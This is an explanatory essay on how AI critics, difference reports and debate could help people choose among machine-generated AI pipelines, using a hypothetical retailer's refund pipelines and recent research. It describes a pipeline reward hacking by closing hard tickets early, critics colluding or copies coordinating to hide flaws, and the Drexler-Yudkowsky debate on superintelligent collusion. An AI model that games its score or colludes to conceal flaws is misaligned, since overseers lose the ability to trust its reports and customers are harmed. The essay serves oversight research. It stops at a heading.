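# AI critics, comparison reports and debates as aids for humans choosing among AI pipelines

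## How people come to choose among machine-built AI pipelines

An AI pipeline is a complete working system made up of models, the prompts they receive, the tools they can call, the control code around them, and the order in which the steps run. The prompts, tools and control code make up the harness. For example, a retailer that wants to handle refund requests automatically needs a program that reads the customer's ticket, looks up the order, gives a model the refund policy, asks it for a decision, perhaps has a second model check that decision, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. The harness can greatly affect performance, and Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark between harnesses built around the same model.

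Until recently, engineers wrote harnesses by hand. They read failed runs, changed a prompt or a rule, and tried again. Software can now do this work, producing dozens of versions in a few hours. Someone then has to choose which of these candidates to use. This person, the selector, often wrote none of the code and has no time to read it.

One response is to have AI help people compare the candidates. This might let people judge systems they could not judge alone. But the AI might also in effect make the choice for them, without anyone checking its judgment.

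### How a search builds pipelines

Meta-Harness is a good example of the method. The search starts with a fixed language model, a few existing harnesses, and a set of tasks that a program can score, called the search set. A coding agent (an AI system that can run developer tools and edit code) has access to a folder containing the source code, scores and execution traces (step-by-step logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs) of every harness tried so far. The agent looks through the folder, guesses why earlier harnesses failed, and writes new ones. The system runs these on the search set, adds the results to the folder, and starts the next round. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

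*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) summarizes the procedure as selecting the candidate with the highest recorded score after the final round. Lee and colleagues generated 109 harnesses for olympiad mathematics and picked one this way. When two goals compete, such as accuracy and cost, the search instead returns a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals. Someone must then choose among them by deciding how much extra cost a gain in accuracy is worth.

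Lee and colleagues also tested how much information the agent needs. On a text-classification task, an agent with only code and scores produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding AI-written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9%, while giving the agent the full traces raised it to 50.0%. A person choosing from a list may need less information than an AI writing code, but the result is still a reason to worry about giving that person a summary. A single evaluation in the study's most demanding setting can produce ten million tokens (word fragments) of logs, and a person could read only a summary of that much text.

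Some searches are now much larger. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) began with 152 proposed directions for making a coding harness cheaper to run. They tested changes in 535 software environments over more than 3,000 runs and kept four mechanisms.

### Why the top score is a poor guide

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models improve simple starting harnesses on four kinds of task, including document research and command-line work. Each task's cases were split into development, validation and test sets. The optimizing model could see detailed results and traces on the development cases, but only an overall score on the validation cases, to help it decide which harness to submit. The test cases stayed hidden until it had submitted one. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation measurement (71%), the submitted harness's test score was lower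 than the best validation score seen during the search.

Selection alone would produce a pattern like this, because every measured score reflects both quality and luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be one that luck has helped. Ursekar and colleagues claim only that the best visible score is optimistic. They do not attribute the whole gap to overfitting, in which candidates fit the particular cases used in the search, because the test cases may simply be harder than the validation cases. Each task had one fixed split, so a harder test set would lower the scores of every run on that task. The average gain over the starting harness on the hidden test was still positive for every optimizer on every task. But an optimistic score can correctly show that a candidate has improved and still be useless for separating two candidates that differ by less than the exaggeration.

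A different approach is to ask what the gains consist of. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain ΔS of an evolved harness over the original into three parts:

ΔS = O + T + G

To find T, they give the original harness as much compute as the evolved one uses, for instance by running it ten times and taking a majority vote, and record how much its score rises. To find O, the part due to overfitting, they disable every benchmark-specific shortcut they can detect in the evolved harness and record how much its score falls. G is the remainder. Undetected shortcuts are counted in G, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on real improvement. Across 21 settings with statistically significant gains, O averaged 54% and T averaged 14%.

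One striking case comes from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, where Meta-Harness was optimizing a harness for a very small model. Over the search, the harness grew from 66 lines to 503 and reached a perfect score. It did so without ever calling the model, using a table of where 47 kinds of object usually turn up and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

Lee and colleagues argued that overfitting in code is easier to catch than overfitting in a model's weights, because hard-coded rules are visible on inspection. The ALFWorld program supports this, since anyone who opened the file would find the table. The argument fits other cases less well. In five of the 21 settings, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and in two of those the audit had found neither a shortcut nor any benefit from extra computing.

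Automated search can still help. The mathematics harness that Lee and colleagues selected raised accuracy on 200 unseen problems by 4.7 points, averaged over five models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found large gains in long games, where there is much to adapt to and feedback is plentiful. On 89 command-line tasks without answer checks, however, evolved harnesses averaged 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% of the harness they started from. Making five independent attempts with the original harness, from which the model selected the one it rated best, reached 72.3%. How far to trust a search therefore depends on the kind of task, which cannot be inferred from the winning score.

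In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a search that tests 1,000 refund-handling pipelines on 400 past tickets. A ticket counts as a success if the pipeline closes it without breaking refund policy. The refunds manager then receives a list of the 16 best pipelines, which score from 84.3% to 86.5%.

Luck could explain that whole list. Suppose all 1,000 pipelines had the same true success rate of 80%. Each measured score would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 1,000 would score about 3.2 standard errors too high, near 86.5%, and the sixteenth about 2.2 too high, near 84.3%. Real candidates are tested on the same tickets and often share code, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but the order of such a list is still mostly noise.

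The top scorer on this list also mishandles tickets that look hard, such as a parcel left with a neighbour or a payment split over two cards. It asks the customer for more documents and closes the ticket. That breaks no policy, so the ticket counts as a success even though the customer gets no refund. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by exploiting its faults instead of doing the task.

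Better testing guards against lucky scores much more readily than against the trick of closing tickets early. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a search that draws every training batch from five benchmarks, so that each edit has to work across domains, and measures success only on held-out tasks. Liu and colleagues fix their metrics before the search begins, keep them out of the optimizing agent's control, and never feed held-out results back into the search. These are sound precautions, but if the retailer scored its 16 finalists on 400 fresh tickets, it would still be counting closed tickets, and the pipeline that closes them early would do well again.

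### Why a person chooses, and why it is hard

The main argument for using human choice as a limit on automated search is that a person can apply standards nobody wrote into the measure. An automated search optimizes whatever measure it is given, but the manager making the final choice can see that closing a hard ticket is not an acceptable way to handle it. As long as the person's verdicts are not fed back into the search, it cannot tune its candidates to please that person.

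Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* that no single metric can reliably grade an open-ended product such as a code repository, because correctness, relevance to the task, reproducibility and code quality all matter and are hard to combine into one score. They find it more natural to ask which of two outputs is better, though in their own system a language model makes that judgment rather than a person.

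Other papers focus more on who is responsible for the result. *A-SAW* (2026) sets out a workflow for software architecture based on the principle that the agent produces and the human decides, with a practitioner's signature transferring responsibility. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) treats human judgment as the increasingly scarce resource in software work and proposes reserving it for candidates that people dispute, that cross a boundary of authority, or that carry serious risk. It also warns that automation can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. For example, a manager who has not answered a refund ticket in two years may sign off on a pipeline without being able to judge it.

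A serious alternative is to have a statistical procedure choose instead of a person. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade individual cases, and the procedure uses the grades to decide which automation rule an organization may deploy. It caps the chance of approving an unsafe rule at a level set in advance, however few grades it has. If it has enough grades and at least one best rule is strictly safe, it finds the highest safe rate of automation among the rules on offer. An expert who read the early-closed tickets would mark them as failures, so the method could catch the retailer's problem. It needs many careful human grades, and its guarantee covers only cases like those the experts saw. For an organization that can collect those grades, it is probably the better choice.

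Where it cannot, the manager has to judge the pipelines as wholes, and that is much harder than judging an answer. An answer is one output to one question, and a reader can check it. A pipeline is a rule for behaving over every ticket that may arrive. Its worth is an average,

V(pipeline) = E[ v(ticket, what the pipeline does with it) ],

over future tickets and over the randomness in the model's replies, where v is what the retailer actually cares about. The manager has not seen the future tickets, and nobody has written v down in full.

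Reading a sample of transcripts is of limited help because it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the early closer mishandles one ticket in 100. A manager who reads 50 of its transcripts at random has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no mishandled ticket. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the manager must read 299 transcripts, and a single bad one would still look like an accident. Reading that many for each of the 16 finalists means reading almost 4,800.

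Miyai and colleagues observe that a task doesn't help rank candidates if they all pass it or all fail it. Their method concentrates testing on tasks with mixed results, weighting each mainly by p(1 − p), where p is the task's past success rate. It matched the final performance of full testing with 80% fewer evaluations. A person choosing which transcripts to read could similarly start with tickets that the finalists handled differently. They would have to compare what the pipelines did rather than their scores, because if one pipeline closes a ticket early and another properly refunds it, the score counts both as successes.

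### How a longer list can hurt

It might seem that a longer shortlist is at least harmless, since the manager can ignore the extra entries. Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost*, show why this is wrong. They consider a chooser who faces several candidate answers, of which a share p are right. Picking at random succeeds with probability p. Let H(p) be the best success rate that the chooser reaches at that share. Their index of selector strength, the odds lift, compares the two as odds and takes the largest ratio over all values of p between 0 and 1:

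Λ = max over p of [ H(p) / (1 − H(p)) ] ÷ [ p / (1 − p) ]

(Strictly, it is a supremum, and H is an upper envelope on performance across lists of different lengths.) An index of 1 means that the chooser does no better than chance. In a simple model of choice, each right candidate has a pull of λ and each wrong one a pull of 1. If r of k candidates are right, the chance of choosing well is

λr / (λr + k − r),

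and the odds lift then equals λ exactly. With one sound candidate on the list, the formula gives these chances of picking it:

| Selector strength λ | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chance) | 50% | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 17% |
| 30 | 97% | 94% | 67% |

Adding one flawed candidate to a list of two lowers the chance of a right choice by fifteen points for the selector of strength 3, but by only three for the selector of strength 30. Adding a candidate can also help, most obviously when it is sound and all the others are flawed. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that no general rule holds in either direction, and that for any λ of 1 or more, another candidate lowers the chance of a right choice in some cases.

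They also measured the index for a small language model choosing among proposed routes for customer-service conversations. Its strength was 2.98 (95% interval 2.49 to 3.58). After a search had added machine-generated workflows to the pool, the estimate was 2.52 (2.09 to 3.07). The intervals overlap, so the drop may be noise. They advise measuring again whenever the pool changes, because strength depends on the candidates as well as the chooser.

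In the same experiment, a portfolio drawn from the larger pool gave the chooser four answers instead of the earlier portfolio's six. The chance that at least one answer was right fell slightly, from 59.5% to 58.3%, but the chooser's accuracy rose from 46.75% to 50.25% because a larger share of the answers were right. A weak chooser can do better with a list that has a higher share of right answers, even if that list is slightly less likely to contain one.

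The measured values come from a model choosing among answers, so they should not be read as estimates for a manager choosing among pipelines. The formula carries over more easily. If four of the retailer's 16 finalists treat hard tickets properly, a manager of strength 3 picks one of the four half the time, assuming all the flawed candidates are equally tempting. If the early closer has a pull of 12 instead of 1 because it is at the top of the list, the manager's chance falls to 34%.

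### What it would mean to restore judgment

Three kinds of aid are meant to raise the manager's strength. A critic is an AI that describes flaws in a candidate. It might list nine tickets that the top-scoring pipeline closed after asking for documents the customer had already sent. A difference report is an AI-written account of how candidates behave differently. It might say that one pipeline closes tickets about disputed deliveries while another sends them to an employee. In a debate, AIs argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge, here the manager, decides. All three aids reduce millions of tokens of behaviour to something a person can read in an afternoon, so they also determine which behaviour the person sees.

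A manager who adopts a good aid's verdict without checking it is deferring to the aid, but will still choose better than before, and the odds lift will rise. Better choices alone therefore don't show that the manager is using their own judgment. An aid restores the manager's judgment only if the manager with the aid chooses better than either would alone and catches the aid's mistakes.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let a be the share of cases in which the aid alone is right. Let u be the rate at which the selector abandons the aid's advice when it is right, and c the rate at which the selector makes the right choice when the advice is wrong. The aided selector is then right with probability

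a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c,

which exceeds a only if (1 − a)c is greater than au. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times u. With one that is right 95% of the time, it must be more than nineteen times u. The better the aid, the more exact the selector's doubts have to be, and a person who overrules a very good aid on a hunch will usually make things worse. If the manager alone is right in 60 choices out of 100 and the aid in 80, a manager who always defers gains 20 right choices and contributes nothing to any of them.

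People can beat the aid on average by catching only some kinds of mistake, so whether they catch its other mistakes needs a separate test. Suppose a critic sometimes misreads an order number and never mentions early closing. A manager who spots the misread numbers could beat the critic on average and still deploy the pipeline that closes early. To test for this, a researcher must count how often people choose well in cases that have a known right answer and in which the aid errs in favour of the candidate exploiting the score.

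## The view that independent critics keep the choice human

A manager who cannot inspect 16 refund pipelines might still choose well among them with help from several AI critics, if the critics share no interest in hiding flaws. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, built a general account of AI safety around this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people can safely use AI systems they do not trust if they divide the work among many systems and keep the important decisions for themselves.

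### The open agency model

In a later essay, Drexler calls this arrangement the open agency model. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, people state a goal in a prompt, and varied generative models propose plans, most of which go unused. Varied critics help people compare the plans and pick one. Agents with narrow tasks, budgets and deadlines then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate monitoring systems report problems so that people can revise it.

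The retailer already has part of this, because its search proposes pipelines and the manager picks one. To complete the agency, the retailer would add critics from several developers and start the chosen pipeline on a small share of tickets, with a cap on its payouts. Another system would report complaints and reopened tickets to the manager. If the critics failed to flag the pipeline that closes hard tickets early, the manager could still catch it from the complaints.

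The arrangement separates AI models by role. A very capable model can fill any of the roles, so the arrangement does not depend on keeping the generators or critics weak. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares it to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody in them understands the whole project. Trust in the result comes from the parts checking one another.

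Drexler also argues for leaving the final choice to a person. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its competence without handing over control. Decisions in missile guidance or financial trading are too fast for this, but the manager can take a week to choose a refund pipeline. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) therefore leaves the choice of plans to humans, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems. The argument assumes that a person can tell the excellent option from the others. The manager cannot do that alone and has to rely heavily on the critics.

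Some researchers doubt that such a division of labour can work for the most ambitious tasks. Nate Soares, replying to Drexler, thinks splitting AI into services may miss what is central to intelligence. That may matter for the large scientific and engineering projects Drexler has in mind, but it matters little for refund pipelines, which existing models can write and criticize.

### Rewarding good advice without rewarding persuasion

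A critic could take over the choice simply by being persuasive. Suppose the retailer rewards a critic according to how well refunds go after it gives its advice. Following the advice would raise the share of customers treated properly by 5 points, and the manager follows it half the time, so the average gain is 2.5 points. Better analysis that made the advice worth 6 points would raise the average gain to 3. If the critic instead exaggerated its warnings until the manager followed its advice 80% of the time, the average gain would be 4, so the critic would get a larger reward for exaggerating than for improving its analysis.

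Drexler proposes to optimize advice for the result it would produce if the client followed it:

E[ result | the client follows the advice ]

The client's likelihood of following the advice no longer affects the score, so exaggeration gains nothing, while better analysis still gains its extra point.

This is harder to apply if the retailer can measure results only when the manager follows the advice. A critic scored on those cases alone could raise its average by talking the manager out of modest improvements. It would be safer to rerun the tickets and score the critic on whether the flaws it reported reappear, whatever the manager decided. Even then, the retailer has to buy its critics from developers, and Drexler warns that if developers compete on demand for their systems, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

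### When checking is easier than producing

Critics would be of little use if judging a pipeline took as much work as building a perfect one. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, considers it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation (*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, 2022). Wei gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike applies the idea to criticism in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says it is easier to check a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it.

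In the refund example, this helps because one ticket can be enough to expose a flaw, while a pipeline is sound only if it handles every kind of ticket acceptably. If a critic names a ticket that the top-scoring pipeline closed early, the manager can open it and confirm the report in a few minutes without having to trust the critic.

If the critic reports no flaws, however, the manager has nothing to check. The pipeline may be sound, or the critic may have missed a flaw or concealed one. Being able to check the critic's claims easily therefore protects the manager much better from false accusations than from unreported flaws.

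The principle also has exceptions. Much of its appeal comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But because NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions, it offers no evidence that checking is easy elsewhere. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Leike grants that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He thinks what matters is whether the principle fails for the tasks people care about, and he claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

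A manager can still avoid hard cases by rejecting any pipeline that is too obscure to judge and asking for a clearer one. Drexler similarly considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The retailer would lose some good pipelines this way, but it has 16 to choose from.

This does not help with flaws that no single ticket reveals. If a pipeline approves 90% of valid claims from one city and 80% from another, each refusal may look like an ordinary mistake. Customers who quietly stop buying after a bad experience leave no trace in the ticket records. In the Instagram example, a user can likewise see that the site loads but not whether it leaks passwords. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces a large disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how easy work is to check. People can safely delegate many kinds of work if checking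 is generally easy, but if it is often hard, they will get work that is good only in the ways they can check.

### Why the number of critics matters

A critic that reports nothing gives the manager nothing to check, so Drexler's case depends on having several critics. Suppose each of five critics has a 30% chance of reporting the early closing. If their chances are independent, at least one will report it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the five always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. For real models, the chance is somewhere in between, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

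The manager's rule for using the reports matters just as much. If the manager acts only when most of the critics agree, the chance of catching the flaw falls to 16%, even with independent critics. The manager does much better by looking into any report that comes with a ticket to check. This brings more false alarms, but the manager can dismiss most of them by reading the ticket.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

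Shared mistakes are one reason critics might all stay silent. Many alignment researchers also worry that capable AIs would cooperate against the people they advise. In the retailer's case, a critic would be colluding if it concealed a flaw to help the generator's pipeline win. Training could encourage this if it rewarded both systems whenever a manager approved a pipeline.

Drexler replies that collusion depends on particular conditions, and that designers can choose the opposite ones. The 2019 report lists five conditions on each side, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds communication as a sixth. The last column applies them to the refund pipelines.

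| Favours collusion | Hinders collusion | Critics of the refund pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | The retailer uses five critics instead of one |
| Collusion survives some defectors | One defector can ruin it | The manager checks any report that names a ticket, even if the other four critics found nothing |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | The critics come from different developers and earn credit for confirmed flaws, never for approvals |
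| Free communication | Few, controlled channels | Each critic works alone and sees the code without its comments |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others mostly cannot observe | Each critic reviews a pipeline once, with no memory of earlier reviews |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of facts that matter strategically | No critic knows which model wrote a pipeline or who else is reviewing it |

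Having many critics helps prevent collusion only if a single critic can spoil it. Rulers who fear a coup often keep their inner circle small, because plotters need only a critical mass and a larger circle gives them more people to recruit. A retailer that approved any pipeline endorsed by three critics would have a similar problem, since going from five critics to ten would raise the number of possible groups of three from 10 to 120.

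Drexler adds that good engineering favours most of these conditions anyway, since diverse critics catch more errors and fixed models give more stable results. This is largely true for the retailer, but the search is an exception. If it works like Meta-Harness, adding the critics' reports to the record its coding agent reads would probably produce better pipelines, but it would also turn a single review into the kind of repeated, observable interaction that favours collusion.

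### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment and is one of its most pessimistic members, has answered Drexler. He imagines 20 systems far smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thinks it is hubris to expect that people could make them do otherwise. The systems might predict one another's behaviour and cooperate with those that seem likely enough to cooperate in return, or they might find a strategy no human has thought of.

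A simple model shows what the two disagree about. Suppose a critic gains 10 by staying silent if all the others stay silent too, but loses 10 if another critic exposes the flaw. Reporting the flaw gains it 4. If Q is the chance that all the others stay silent, silence is worth

10Q − 10(1 − Q) = 20Q − 10,

which is more than 4 only if Q is above 70%. With five critics, each has four others to worry about. If each of those four independently stays silent with probability 90%, Q is 66%, and reporting pays better. At 95%, Q is 81%, and silence pays better. Raising the number of critics to ten brings Q back down to 63%, but if each critic is 99% likely to stay silent, Q is 91% even with ten.

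Drexler wants to lower Q by using more critics, making them less alike and limiting what they know about each other. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to find ways to raise it. Drexler argues that greater intelligence could also work against collusion, because a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist could also infer that it faces systems unlike it, including adversarial judges, and conclude that deception is too risky.

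Drexler also objects that Yudkowsky never states the assumptions under which collusion would be inevitable. He cites Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion relied on many implicit assumptions. Drexler thinks that ruling out a promising approach to safety would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof. He accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector and that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asks how those weak systems would protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could help people design and build strong defences in advance.

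The retailer does not need its critics to protect the world, so Yudkowsky's concession about weaker systems covers much of its case. But he did not say how weak the systems would have to be, and the retailer will probably replace its critics with stronger models over time. His second objection applies to critics of any strength. AIs that watch each other for deception have to reason about deception and about other minds, and he would rather build a system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. A critic that is good at spotting how a pipeline might fool the manager would also know a good deal about how to do it.

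### Copies of one model

Similarity may be the hardest of these conditions to avoid, because the easiest way to get five critics is to give one model five different prompts. Copies may have no reason to expose each other, since a copy that reasons about its situation could conclude that the others will decide as it does and will stay silent if it does. Nobody has a reliable way to make a model treat its copies as unrelated models.

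Drexler accepts much of this. He says that copies of a model will always give the same answers to the same inputs, and that they might also give deceptive answers that support each other when the inputs differ. For some purposes, a designer must therefore count several copies as a single source of information. In those cases, five agreeing reports from one model would give the manager little more assurance than a single report.

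Copies of the same model can still help cover more ground. If one prompt directs the model to disputed deliveries and another to split payments, the two critics will examine different tickets and may find different flaws. The manager can check each flaw directly, so it does not matter that both reports came from the same model. But if five copies report finding no flaws, it would be a mistake to count their reports as five separate assurances.

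Drexler also suggests safeguards that work on copies. Copies that cannot communicate cannot coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and they cannot time their actions together without a shared clock. Auditors can restore a saved copy and run it many times on slightly different inputs. The retailer could show a critic the same pipeline under several authors' names and see whether the critic's report changes.

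### What the argument proves

Drexler describes the argument as a "there-exists" claim against a "for-all" claim. His opponents hold that highly capable AIs would collude under every arrangement, so one possible arrangement without collusion is enough to refute their claim. Describing a similar arrangement that would fail does not answer him, since his claim would still be true.

His argument is a good reply to anyone who rules out the whole approach, but the retailer needs to know whether its own five critics will report what they find. A plausible way for that arrangement to fail matters a great deal to the retailer, even if it doesn't refute Drexler's general claim. Drexler agrees that anyone choosing between approaches has to weigh such possible failures. He also thinks that arrangements of many AIs can complement efforts to make each AI more trustworthy.

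The retailer could gather some evidence by adding pipelines with known faults to the list, without telling the critics, and counting how often each critic reports the faults. If each critic catches 30% of the faults but the five together catch only 35%, they mostly catch the same ones, and using five critics is little better than using one. The test works only if the critics cannot tell a planted pipeline from a real one. It also provides little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

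### Lessons from auditing and competition law

Human institutions have long dealt with people who collude when they are supposed to compete or check each other. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the remedies into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest an AI version of each. Their work is conceptual, and they do not test all the remedies.

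They do cite experiments in which AI systems colluded over prices. In one simulation, simple learning programs that set prices for competing firms learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating or being told to collude. Collusion therefore doesn't require great intelligence or a conscious plot. But these programs made repeated decisions in a market with few sellers, and Drexler's list associates both conditions with collusion. Another study found that language models setting prices colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. Both results support the list, although setting prices is a very different task from criticizing pipelines.

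The retailer could easily copy several human practices. Competition authorities often prefer sealed bids because bidders in open auctions can signal to each other and punish anyone who breaks an agreement. The retailer could likewise have each critic submit its report without seeing the others'. Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody grows too close to the firms they oversee, and the retailer could regularly replace some of its critics. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team tuning AI agents for performance not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. At the retailer, this would mean that the team running the search does not decide which criticisms reach the manager. Idowu and colleagues also suggest random audits as well as audits after warnings, so the manager might read a few tickets from pipelines that every critic had passed.

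Leniency is harder to apply to AI critics. When European truck makers ran a price cartel, MAN revealed it and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members paid. A retailer could give extra credit to the first critic that exposes a flaw the others left out. That might encourage false reports, which is another reason to require a ticket that the manager can check. A model may also have learned to stay silent without representing this as collusion, in which case it could not report the collusion.

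Sanctions also work less well on models than on companies, because a developer can slightly alter a penalized model and release it under a new name with a clean record. The retailer would do better to hold the developer responsible, for example by ending its contract. Adding an AI monitor to watch the critics raises the same problem again, because the monitor might also cooperate with them.

The hardest problem is telling whether critics are coordinating or just happen to behave alike. If all five critics miss the early closing, they may be colluding, or they may all have learned from similar text that a closed ticket is a success. Idowu and colleagues note that shared training data and similar designs can produce patterns that look like coordination. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know how independent critics normally behave, and this may not be known for a new kind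 of task.

They suggest replaying an episode with communication changed or partly removed. The retailer could have a model reword the pipeline's prompts without changing its behaviour, then run the critics again. If the critics now report the early closing, something in the original wording probably kept them from reporting it, and the retailer should control that channel. If they still miss it, a shared blind spot is more likely, though the test cannot rule out collusion that needs no signal. The retailer should then look for a critic with a different background, perhaps an employee who has answered refund tickets.

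## The view that opposed advocates can inform a weaker judge

Drexler's arrangement fails if every critic has a reason to stay silent. A second view is that AIs can inform a judge even if all of them are biased, as long as their biases conflict, so that each has a reason to expose what the others would hide. Courts rely on a similar conflict when a jury hears two lawyers who both want to win.

In the refund example, suppose pipeline A is the early closer at the top of the list and pipeline B is another finalist. The manager would have one AI argue for deploying A and another for deploying B, instead of asking critics for flaws, and would then choose between the two pipelines.

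### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game of this kind. Two AIs receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each AI tries only to win.

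This zero-sum reward removes the main incentive to collude, because two debaters cannot both gain, as the five critics in the earlier model could by all staying silent. Irving and colleagues add that repeating the game does not change the best way to play it. But this assumes that the debaters care only about winning. If both came from a vendor that wanted the retailer to deploy A, B's advocate might lose on purpose.

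The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that would have to be tested in experiments with human judges.

In their example, two AIs debate where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could change their mind after each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to affect the decision. A side that abandons its answer, such as by switching to Hawaii, loses.

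The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and can stay short, whereas the complete case for Bali would include every point, every reply and every reply to a reply. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is still good evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur who could not evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can learn who is probably better by watching them play.

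### Settling a long argument by checking one step

The same idea works for claims about large amounts of data. Suppose A's advocate claims that A treated at least 340 of the 400 test tickets properly, while B's advocate has counted only 310. A's advocate must say how many of the 340 are among the first 200 tickets and how many are among the last 200. If the total is too high, at least one of these numbers is too high, and B's advocate points to it. A's advocate then splits that half the same way. After at most nine splits, one ticket is left, and the manager reads it and decides the debate.

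The manager decides what counts as proper treatment, so B's advocate can win by pointing to a ticket that A closed early, even though that ticket is a success in the official score.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation consists of s elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most

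log₂ s + 3

bits. The first term identifies the disputed step, and the other three bits are enough to check it. For a billion operations, the total is about 33 bits. The debaters still have to write out and search all billion steps, and the proof assumes that they have unlimited computing power.

Arguments about code can narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a debate over a large software change. The reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the change.

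Debate doesn't work if the debaters can invent evidence. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The retailer would have to ensure that advocates quote tickets and code only from records they cannot alter. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues prevented invented evidence by letting two AIs argue about an image of a handwritten digit only by revealing its pixels. The judge, a simple program, saw just six pixels, and the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

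### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished solution can supervise problems in NP. If the same judge watches a debate, they can supervise any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. It includes, for example, working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

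Debate gets its extra power from the replies. To show that a problem has a solution, an AI needs one statement x that passes the judge's check H, written ∃x H(x). In a debate of two statements, x has to pass the check against every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(x, y). Each further statement adds another quantifier, and debates whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can solve any problem in PSPACE.

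The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with no limit on computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to show that a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can safely do.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption because it means an honest debater can always find the wrong step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) weakened this assumption with protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the protocols require a debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be infeasible. An AI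 may have learned shortcuts that give it the answer quickly, while an argument a person could follow would be far too long to write down. The debaters would then have to split the argument into parts and write out only the parts in dispute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

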